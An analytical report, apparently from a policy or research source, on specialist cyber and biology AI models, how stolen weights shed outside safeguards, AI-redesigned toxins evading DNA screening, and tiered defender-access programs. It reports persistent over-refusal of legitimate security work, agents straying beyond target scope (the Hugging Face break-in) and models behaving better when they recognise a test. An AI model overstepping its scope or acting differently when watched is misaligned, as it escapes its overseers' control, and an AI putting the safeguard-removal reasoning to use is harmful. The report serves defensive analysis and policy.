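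OpenAI needed more than one attempt to reduce refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI says security researchers had complained of persistent refusals. One request was for a program to bypass the protection on a Mac's stored passwords. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol both with and without its outside guardrails.

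The source of Astra's refusals is less clear than the source of Sol's. If they come from the weights, a stolen copy would still refuse to attack remote targets, and the thief would have to train that behavior away. If OpenAI still had a filter running in front of the model, some of the refusals would disappear as soon as the thief ran the copy elsewhere.

### Training a model to stay within its targets

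OpenAI began focusing on scope after its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Park, it also trained GPT-6 Cyber to obey limits on its actions and report its results accurately.

GPT-6 Cyber strayed far less often than GPT-5.6-Cyber in OpenAI's test with decoy services, and Riley notes that its rate fell to zero when OpenAI added safety instructions. But Park reports that Astra also scored zero on this test, so much of the improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber may have come from Astra rather than from anything OpenAI did to make the specialist.

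A good score on decoys is also limited evidence of how a model will behave on real networks. Six days after publishing *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures in one setting does not show that a model is reliable in others. The card also discusses "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade it. A model that recognises a decoy as part of a test may behave better than it would on a real network.

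A model usually can't verify who has the right to test a machine, so a stolen copy would probably keep to a thief's list of targets as closely as to a researcher's. This could help the thief, because attacks on unrelated machines give defenders more chances to notice the model. The model's accurate reports of which attacks worked would also help the thief.

### Why a "defensive" model keeps its general ability

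A fine-tuned model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, which covers far more text and code than security training does. Security training usually leaves most of that knowledge in place. It can damage other abilities if it is too narrow or goes on too long, but GPT-6 Cyber shows little sign of this, scoring within half a point of Astra on ordinary software engineering.

"Defensive" therefore describes the developer's intended customers and uses, not a limit on what the model can do. Making GPT-6 Cyber did not require OpenAI to remove any offensive ability, and some of the model's largest gains over Astra were in writing exploits. Someone who stole it could also use it to write ordinary software, translate stolen documents or draft deceptive messages to a company's staff.

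The thief would also get the model's knowledge of biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the company's newer general models for dangerous ability in biology and chemistry as well as in cybersecurity. A security model fine-tuned from one like these would keep most of that knowledge. The stolen copy might also keep its trained refusals on biology, but it would come without the classifiers that screen biology requests.

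### Which safeguards go with a stolen copy

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes four kinds of protection: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Alignment means training the model to behave as intended, so it is in the weights. Sandboxing, which means running the model in a closed environment, depends on software around the model, as do blocking and monitoring. Sorting individual safeguards the same way shows which would remain after a theft.

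| Safeguard | Where it is | After someone steals the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | They go with the copy |
| Scope training | In the weights | It goes with the copy, but the thief sets the scope |
| Safety instructions | In text the developer supplies with a request | The thief can leave them out |
| Sandboxes and reviews of risky actions | In software around the model | The thief can run the model without them |
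| Blocking classifiers | On the developer's machines | They no longer screen anything |
| Identity checks and security keys | In the developer's account system | The thief needs no account |
| Logs and account bans | With the developer | The developer sees no requests and has no account to close |

By fine-tuning the copy, a thief could weaken its scope training as well as its refusals.

Much of the protection comes from safeguards outside the weights, which a thief would not receive. Astra scored zero on ExploitGym with its ordinary safeguards on and 42.4% when OpenAI relaxed them. If OpenAI relaxed them as it did for Sol, by removing outside guardrails, the weights were the same in both tests. Someone who stole Astra would then start with a model close to the 42.4% version, even though the public had only used the version that scored zero.

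How much restraint a stolen specialist model retains depends on how its developer made it. Because Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share their weights, a thief who stole either would get the same trained refusals. Those refusals presumably block little security work, since Anthropic gives defenders the same model without retraining it.

OpenAI's approach leaves more restraint in the general model. A thief would have to retrain GPT-5.6 Sol before it would do much advanced offensive work, but GPT-5.6-Cyber would do that work without retraining. GPT-6 Cyber would too, and it is somewhat more skilled and has been trained to keep to a list of targets.

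An output-only service may have no special model to steal. OpenAI's Codex Security, for example, monitors a customer's code, checks suspected flaws and proposes fixes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that by April 2026 Codex Security had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The product's software keeps customers to this task by controlling what reaches the model and what comes back. This can be a strong protection against a dishonest customer, but someone who steals the weights could bypass it and put any request to the model directly. They would still have to build their own software to organise large scans.

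### Is a stolen permissive variant worse than a stolen general model?

Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Cyber out of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. That concern is reasonable, mainly because a stolen copy of GPT-6 Cyber would attack remote applications on the first day, whereas Astra might refuse until the thief had retrained it. Retraining takes enough hardware and people who know how to train large models, and a clumsy attempt could make the model worse at its work. During that time, defenders would be fixing the flaws the thief hoped to use.

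This advantage may grow as developers get better at training refusals. OpenAI says Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol did while refusing fewer harmless ones. If the refusals in general models become harder to remove, a model without them will be worth more to a thief. The specialist's extra skill also gives a thief some advantage, especially in long attacks.

However, the difference in ability is small. OpenAI rated both Sol and its security fine-tuned version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, "High" for cybersecurity. It rated both Astra and its fine-tuned version, GPT-6 Cyber, "Critical", the level above. Fine-tuning for security did not change either model's rating, whereas moving from Sol to Astra raised it. Each rating covers a wide range of ability, though, so two models at the same level can still differ.

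The specialist's lead also does not last long. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, and by September one of the company's general models beat it by ten points on ExploitGym. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra 12 days after announcing GPT-6 Cyber. A thief with a general model can also close some of the gap by giving it more time. Help Net Security reports that, according to OpenAI, sophisticated attackers already get stronger results from existing models by using more computing power on each task.

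The danger of a stolen model therefore depends on who has it. GPT-6 Cyber would be much more dangerous than Astra in the hands of a criminal group that buys leaked weights and has nobody who can retrain them. A government with its own AI researchers could probably remove Astra's refusals itself, so stealing GPT-6 Cyber instead would mostly save it time. OpenAI would gain little protection against such a government by guarding GPT-6 Cyber's weights more closely than Astra's.

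## Biological defence models and their misuse

In biology, defensive work includes much of ordinary medicine. The same AI model may help one laboratory design a drug and another judge how dangerous a new virus is. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes one such specialist model, released in April 2026. GPT-Rosalind searches scientific papers, analyses genetic data, predicts how changes to a protein will affect it and plans experiments. As in computer security, some of these tasks would help an attacker far more than others.

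### What the models do, and what an attacker could use

Among biological defence models, those that detect outbreaks are probably the least useful to an attacker. They can help public health agencies notice unusual patterns of disease sooner in hospital records, laboratory results and sewage. An attacker has little need to detect outbreaks and can't see most of the records.

Models can also help screen DNA orders. As Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains, a scientist who wants to study a protein sends its genetic code to a company that makes DNA, and a vial arrives within days. Before making the DNA, the company runs the order through software that looks for sequences linked to toxins or disease-causing organisms. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the company also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate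 and whether the stated purpose is plausible. A model that does these checks well mostly helps defenders, but knowing where the screening fails would help an attacker, much as a list of unrepaired software flaws would.

Designing vaccines and treatments overlaps more with attack, because it requires a general ability to make molecules that affect the body in a chosen way. Much of the remaining work, such as showing that a treatment is safe, does not interest someone who wants to cause harm.

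Pathogen assessment is the most sensitive of these tasks. A scientist has to understand what makes a disease dangerous in order to judge which new strains are a serious concern, and an attacker wants to know the same thing. Help with failed experiments is also hard to restrict, since a routine laboratory problem can look the same whatever the experiment is for.

### How researchers tested and repaired DNA screening

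In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist who works on protein engineering, wanted to know whether AI could redesign a known toxin so that screening software would no longer recognise it. Protein-design tools can propose a protein with a similar shape to a natural one but a different sequence, which Microsoft compares to paraphrasing a sentence. The pair used open-source tools to design variants of the poison ricin on a computer. The DNA companies Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies helped them run the designs through existing screening software, which did not detect them.

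The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes a screening program, tested it on 10,000 AI-modified versions of a toxin, and it caught almost none. At a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised Horvitz not to distribute the paper describing the problem.

The researchers treated the weakness like a serious software vulnerability and kept it secret until the makers of the screening programs could fix it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. *Science* published the resulting study by Wittmann and colleagues in October 2025.

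Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that in the full study, which was much larger than the first test, the team generated about 76,000 designs from 72 harmful proteins, including toxins and proteins that help viruses infect people. They ran the DNA for these designs through four screening programs. The programs flagged nearly all of the proteins in their natural forms. On the redesigned versions, two programs did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most through, according to a news account that Schneier (2025) quotes in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the weakest program flagged only about 23% of the designs.

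Three of the four programs received updates. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a report on the same work by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives a final average detection rate of 97%, but only for the designs that computer measures rated as more likely to work like the natural protein. Ticong gives an average of 72% after the updates, apparently for all the designs. The 72% figure is less worrying than it looks, because many of the designs would probably not fold into a working protein, and a screening program has little reason to stop a harmless one.

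The team didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have been toxic. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, looked into this by making harmless proteins in a laboratory. They found that a redesigned protein with the right predicted shape did not necessarily work. They concluded that the design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped screening. An attacker could not have relied on the computer's output without testing the designs, which took a lot of time, skill and money.

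In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) retested the four patched screening programs under harder conditions. Two performed robustly without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The researchers conclude that patched programs work against widely used design tools. Many of them work for companies that make or use such programs, which gives them an interest in that conclusion, but they also expect the programs to become less effective as design tools improve. The programs look for resemblance to known threats, and nobody yet has a replacement ready that predicts what an unfamiliar protein would do. Schneier, a security expert, expects AI's ability to design something deadly to advance faster than its ability to detect it. The experiments so far don't show this happening, but they cover only the design tools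 of the past few years.

The journal Science rejected the first version of the study because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce, but the missing details might have helped an attacker. To resolve this, the researchers placed the sensitive data and software with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. Anyone who wants them must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access.

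IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to critical software. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. The rules let IBBIS release material once the danger has passed, and provide for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage dangerous information.

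The arrangement has lasted beyond one paper, since IBBIS also controls access to the sensitive data from the 2026 tests. But it relies on the committee's judgement and on researchers keeping their promises. Once someone has copied a file, IBBIS can't cut off their access the way an AI developer can by closing a customer's account.

### How scientists get access to restricted models

AI developers also try to separate legitimate biologists from everyone else, and their first attempts inconvenienced many legitimate users. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when Claude Fable 5 began switching to a weaker model for questions on biology and other sensitive subjects. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests.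 The change mainly helped with teaching and everyday health questions, such as interpreting a patient's laboratory results.

Professional biologists gained less. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says Fable models would continue to block work in professional biology and drug development, leaving researchers in those fields with the company's Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government on a separate program for access to its stronger Mythos models and had enrolled the first participants.

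This became the Life Sciences Verification Program. In September it was open by invitation only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, but life scientists can now apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2 with reduced biology safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported in June that the cybersecurity safeguards would stay, so an approved biologist probably still can't use the model to write exploits.

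The data rules may also be stricter for biologists. Anthropic describes its temporary exception to 30-day data retention as applying to the security program, so it can probably review a biologist's recent requests if something seems wrong.

OpenAI has several programs for life scientists:

| OpenAI program | Who can apply | What approval provides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose biology research fits their institutional mission | The company's general models, for the uses in the approved application |
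| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with business agreements, and US university laboratories through a separate plan | OpenAI's most capable biology models |
| Rosalind Biodefense Program | Verified academic, nonprofit and government laboratories, and small biotechnology companies | GPT-Rosalind free of charge |
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |

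OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the first program's terms. Approved uses can include vaccine development, public health, diagnostics and supervised teaching. In the application form, OpenAI asks organisations to confirm that staff can report misconduct, that they have basic controls against insider threats, and that a named person oversees access. Organisations must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect someone has misused their access or obtained it without permission. OpenAI can suspend organisations without a refund.

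OpenAI at first offered GPT-Rosalind only to large business customers in the United States, but opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* adds that a subscription alone does not give access. The free biodefence programme began in May, according to ypyl's *OpenAI Opens Free Access to GPT-Rosalind Biodefense Model* (2026).

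OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers approved institutions a "less restricted" service, so some restrictions remain. The company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access. In the trusted access program, a customer who uses a model for something outside the approved application breaks the contract. This contract term is a weaker barrier than a refusal by the model, because it depends on someone noticing the breach.

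OpenAI mostly approves institutions for its biology programs, but it also verifies individuals for its security program. Approving institutions suits biology because serious research usually needs a laboratory and an employer, while a skilled security researcher may work alone at home. A university or drug company can also supervise its staff in person. However, a dishonest employee of an approved institution may look more trustworthy to the developer than an honest outsider.

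### How much the models help with laboratory work

Recent models do very well at computational biology. OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on unpublished RNA sequences, so the model could not have memorized the answers. Dyno compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts in AI and biology. The model's best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile for predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th for generating sequences. These ranks overstate the model's ability if a scientist could not have told in advance which submission was best.

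The specialist model GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, which covers research work such as finding papers and designing laboratory procedures. Its lead was largest in planning the materials for copying pieces of DNA, which is routine work in molecular biology.

Anthropic's results suggest that a specialist's lead in biology can be small. In one test, a model had to design a new protein that attaches to a chosen target, a common step in developing drugs. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while Opus 5.5, a general model, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A thief who stole Opus 5.5 and overcame its safeguards would therefore have a model nearly as capable at this task as Mythos 5.2.

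These tests don't show how much further a person would get in a laboratory with a model's help. A real experiment can fail because of contaminated materials or poor technique, and a model that sees only a written description may not be able to work out why. Controlled trials that compare people doing the same laboratory work with and without the model being tested would be much better evidence. To measure how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do, the people without it should have textbooks, search engines and freely available models.

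There is some evidence that AI designs can work outside a computer. In April 2025, the US National Academy of Sciences said that AI tools could not design a virus from scratch. *ADAPT* notes that five months later, researchers published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI, for a virus that infects bacteria. The genomes closely resembled natural ones, and existing screening could detect them. Skilled scientists did this work, so it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do, but it shows how quickly claims about the limits of these tools can become outdated.

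### How biology differs from computer security

A cyber specialist model can carry out much of an attack by itself, as OpenAI's Astra models did on the UK's simulated company network. A biology specialist can give advice or produce a design, but someone still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and check whether it succeeded. OpenAI relies on this difficulty in its GPT-5.6 system card, where it argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, which safeguards can interrupt at several points.

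The need for materials makes a stolen biology model less dangerous in the short term, especially if the thief has no laboratory. Wittmann and colleagues call DNA synthesis a "choke point" because it turns a digital design into something physical. Screening by DNA companies doesn't depend on the AI developer, so it would continue even if a thief had removed every restriction from a stolen model, but Ticong notes that some suppliers do not screen orders. Screening would also do less to stop a government with its own laboratories, and Drew Endy of Stanford warns that attention to software flaws could distract from the greater threat of secret state weapons programs.

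Biology is more dangerous because defences take so long to build. A software company may fix a flaw within days, but a new vaccine or treatment has to be developed, tested and manufactured. OpenAI says that a new drug in the United States typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to approval. Vaccines can arrive much faster in an emergency, but even then people may be exposed for months. Because of this delay, and because filters will miss some threats, *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) argues for investment in rapid laboratory testing and adaptable manufacturing.

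Slow defences also keep stolen biology weights useful for longer. Software repairs gradually reduce the value of a stolen security model, but most knowledge about disease does not become outdated this way because the human immune system cannot be patched like software. A thief would therefore have more time to learn how to use a biology model. DNA screening is an exception because it runs on software, and it improved within months of the researchers' warning.

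The worst case is also more severe in biology. A cyberattack can kill people, for example by shutting down a hospital, but the victims can usually disconnect machines and restore them from backups. A contagious disease can keep spreading long after the attacker has stopped. Most toxins, however, harm only the people exposed to them, so the 72 proteins in the screening study are a poor guide to the worst case.

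Because one successful attack could do so much harm, developers have reason to restrict biology models even if misuse is very unlikely. The same reasoning supports blocking more harmless questions about biology than about security, although doing so also delays work on treatments. Attempts at misuse seem to be rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, whereas attacks on computers happen constantly. This suggests that everyday risk is low, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and it describes a period when few people had access to capable models.

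Stealing a frontier biology model gives an attacker less of an advantage when small, specialised models are available. These small models do a narrow task, such as proposing protein structures, and researchers often release them for anyone to download. Wittmann and colleagues exposed the weakness in DNA screening using only open-source design tools. An attacker who already knows how to use such tools may gain little from a stolen frontier model. Someone with less expertise could gain more, because a frontier model can explain results, choose between tools and plan the next step.

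Open tools also limit how much protection developers can provide by guarding their largest models. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) cites Epoch AI's database of 1,196 biological AI models. Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguards, including 1.4% of those that were not language models. Many may be harmless enough to need none, but about one in five was a fine-tuned version of an existing model, so a dangerous ability can pass from one model to others along with the lack of safeguards. Jaime Yassif of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative wants developers to build protections into protein-design tools. That could make future tools safer, but it would not change the copies people have already downloaded.

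## How verified defenders get access, and to what

OpenAI at first let people apply for access to its security models and checked their identities, while Anthropic itself picked a small group of organisations to use its models. Both companies now run programs with several tiers, and users who prove more about themselves face fewer restrictions.

### How the two programs began

OpenAI started its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company wanted to check the person as well as the request, since a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated process, and a few organisations could try more permissive models by invitation. In April, OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added access tiers,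 the highest of which included GPT-5.4-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how approval changed the models' responses. OpenAI asked for a proof of concept for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. With ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a program to check whether a site ran an affected version. With trusted access, it wrote the proof of concept. When OpenAI then asked for a test on a live server, GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and ran it successfully against a local test service.

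The example includes no check that the user owned the live server. OpenAI had verified the user's identity but relied on the user's word about the target. The company acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether they had permission.

Many defenders were still running into refusals that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI reorganised trusted access under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for offensive testing.

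Anthropic launched its first program, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) names three of the roughly 50 initial partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose software was so widely used that an attack on it could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

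This is a sensible way to use a small number of places, because one repair by such a partner protects many people. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. But Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, and it could not pick them all by hand.

Anthropic already had a second program, the Cyber Verification Program, which took applications. It originally had a single level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic divided the program into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. Glasswing members move into the highest tier and don't need new approval for current models.

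### What Anthropic's tiers allow

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, and sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, imitation of real attackers, and development of exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques |
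| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security requirements | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, seven-day limit on API keys, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, and background checks | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
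| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None; slower than Red Team Access |
| Banned | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent | The same | The same |

An API key is a long password that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Phishing-resistant login uses a credential that works only on the genuine website, so an attacker cannot steal it with a fake login page.

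All three tiers include Mythos 5.2 and keep its safeguards for research biology. Only the cybersecurity safeguards differ. In April, Anthropic let only about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview. By October, an individual researcher with a paid subscription and a passport could apply to use a later Mythos model. Anthropic's classifiers would still block exploit development, so the safety of this wider access depends heavily on how well they distinguish confirming a flaw from exploiting it.

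The new tiers are stricter in one respect. Anthropic promised in a September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), to stop blocking basic penetration testing, red teaming (imitating an attacker with the owner's permission) and bug bounty work, in which researchers earn rewards for reporting flaws. New applicants need Red Team Access for the first two, and individuals can't apply for it.

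From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends that customers switch to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity and receives a temporary credential instead of storing a permanent one. Under the current rule, someone who steals a key could have up to a week to use it. That could be long enough to find serious flaws in many programs, especially just after Anthropic releases a stronger model.

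### From application to working account

A penetration testing firm applies for Red Team Access through Anthropic's Verification Portal. An administrator must apply from the account in which the firm will use the model, because approval does not carry over to the firm's other accounts. If the firm buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the administrator also links that cloud account and runs a command to prove control of it.

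Anthropic then checks the business and the applicant. The business gives its legal name, address and registration number. The applicant provides a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

The firm also needs evidence that it does security work, such as recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability or a recognised accreditation in penetration testing. A smaller firm without such evidence can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services publicly and employs two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also supply a recent client reference, contract or test report with the confidential parts removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

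Next, the firm attests to its security controls, describes its work and accepts the program's terms. If it already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that access while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application.

After approval, an administrator must still assign the program to a workspace in Anthropic's developer console, a separate area with its own users and settings, and add only members of the team named in the application. The workspace stays inactive until the administrator turns off API keys. The limit is 75 people, and every administrator of the organisation counts towards it. If the firm exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes enough people.

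Even then, the firm can't use the model for its main business. The first approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems. Testing a client's network needs a second one, which takes about a week, and Anthropic can remove a firm from the program for serving customers without that second approval.

Anthropic can check some of the requirements itself, including the photo ID, the accreditation and the workspace settings, but it asks the firm to attest that staff have had background checks. An in-house red team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These promises give Anthropic a reason to remove a customer who breaks them, but they can't prevent the first unauthorised attack.

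OpenAI focuses more on securing individual users' accounts. An applicant for Daybreak Blue must have a paid plan and register at least two secure ways to sign in. One must be a physical security key whose secret can't be copied to another device. OpenAI checks the key's model using signed information from the key, so a passkey stored on a phone doesn't qualify. The applicant then verifies their identity, selects the key for Daybreak and waits for a decision.

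For these accounts, OpenAI turns off password logins and codes sent by email or text message, since an attacker could intercept them. Someone who loses every key can start recovery with a saved code but must wait 48 hours to finish, and support staff can't bypass the process. Anyone who turns off the extra security can lose Daybreak access and has to verify their identity again.

These rules make it much harder to steal an account remotely, but they do less to stop its owner from misusing it or handing over the key. The identity checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked those users to reapply.

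### What OpenAI's tiers provide

OpenAI divides Daybreak access as follows:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Sorting vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, writing detection rules, responding to incidents and checking patches | Advanced authorised security testing and controlled vulnerability research |
| Who can apply | Adults and organisations, including governments | Approved organisations; a few individuals have access as exceptions |
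| General models with fewer refusals | Earlier models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, plus GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | All of these, plus GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Security models | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| Security requirements | A physical security key for individuals; separate checks for organisations | Stronger verification and access controls |
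| Banned | Unauthorised testing, resale or sharing of access, and use in products for customers | The same |

OpenAI's access pages don't state user limits or target review times. OpenAI's earlier description of the tiers lists penetration testing and exploit development as Red work, and Anthropic's Red Team Access covers both as well. Red customers can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but Shao reports that OpenAI initially approved only a small number of customers for GPT-6 Cyber. Those customers must also pass a check of their security setup.

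Anthropic gives users in its lowest tier access to Mythos and relies on classifiers to block the more dangerous work. OpenAI does not give Blue users its specialist models, and it keeps ordinary safeguards on its newest general models for them. The only exception is for Blue users whose organisation has Red approval, who can get fewer refusals from GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra.

Someone who stole an individual Blue account, the lower tier, would get older or smaller general models with loosened safeguards, while a stolen Defense Access account would give them a stronger model with more safeguards. Theft of a Defense Access account is worse if the thief can get past those safeguards, but the account may be less useful to them otherwise.

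OpenAI also requires customers to enable Daybreak for the request they are making. In Codex, its programming tool, the setting is off by default. For software that connects directly to the model, an organisation's owner must first enable it for a particular project. This prevents ordinary coding work from running with loosened safeguards by accident, but an intruder who takes over an enabled account could also use the setting.

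Approved users of both programs can still have requests refused or blocked by classifiers. OpenAI says a request may fail because it is too ambiguous, and Anthropic says it is still trying to reduce mistaken blocks on permitted work. These restrictions will frustrate some honest customers, but they also limit what a dishonest customer can do after passing an identity check.

### Why developers want to keep records

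A developer often can't recognise an attack from one request. An intruder might ask a model to map a network on Monday, test a login on Tuesday and copy a database on Thursday. A penetration tester might make the same three requests. The requests become more suspicious if the database belongs to a hospital that has never hired the account's owner, but a system that judges each request separately may miss the pattern.

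Under zero data retention, OpenAI has no logs of customers' content to search for such patterns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for these customers examine one interaction at a time, although some serious risks appear only across several. A developer that keeps records can connect requests from different days, have a person examine those an automated system flagged, and check after an attack whether a suspected account asked for help with it.

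Anthropic requires data retention for all customers in the Cyber Verification Program except those who already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Under the program's earlier version, Anthropic let customers with zero data retention create a separate workspace for security work and allow data retention only there.

The program also requires human review by default. Amazon Bedrock, which offers other companies' models, does not yet support human review of Anthropic's automated safety flags, so Anthropic offers the program there only to customers exempt from data retention. On one of Google's cloud services, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

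Customers have good reasons to dislike this, because the records can contain their private source code and detailed descriptions of flaws they have not yet fixed. A bank that lets an AI developer store them has to trust the developer's security as well as its own, since a thief who broke into the records could learn how to attack the bank.

Both developers are working on compromises. Anthropic's planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps records in the customer's own storage. OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the OpenAI system would send the company a narrowly defined safety signal without exposing the underlying content. Customers must set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber with zero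 data retention.

These compromises could work well against obvious misuse, but probably less well when the evidence is ambiguous, because the developer's staff may have little to read beyond the automated alert. Customers who store their own records might also be able to tamper with them unless the storage system prevents it.

### Services that return only the result

A developer can avoid some of these problems by never letting the customer prompt the model directly. Anthropic's Claude Security has worked this way with Mythos 5 since August. After an administrator at the customer's company enables the service, a user selects a repository (a project's collection of code) and starts a scan. Mythos 5 searches the code and returns a list of suspected flaws. Each entry includes the flaw's category, a severity rating, a suggested fix, and a rating of how confident the model is that the flaw is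 real.

To repair a flaw, the user opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but access to Mythos 5 does not carry over. Anthropic says that Claude Code uses the models the customer already has, with their usual safeguards, and that a person must approve every patch before the customer can apply it.

The customer chooses what to scan, which findings to pursue and whether to accept each fix. They can also discuss the fix with an ordinary model, but they can't give instructions to Mythos 5, ask it a follow-up question or read its unedited output. They do have some indirect influence over the scan, because comments and other text in the code could affect the model. Anthropic says that it and the other companies that build Mythos into their products take measures to verify that the model keeps to its intended task.

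Anthropic argues that access through Claude Security carries much less risk than direct access, and for exploits the argument is strong. Someone with direct access can ask the model for a flaw, then a proof of concept, then a version that works on a particular target, and can try again after each refusal. A Claude Security customer can ask for flaws, but not for a proof of concept or a version that works on a particular target.

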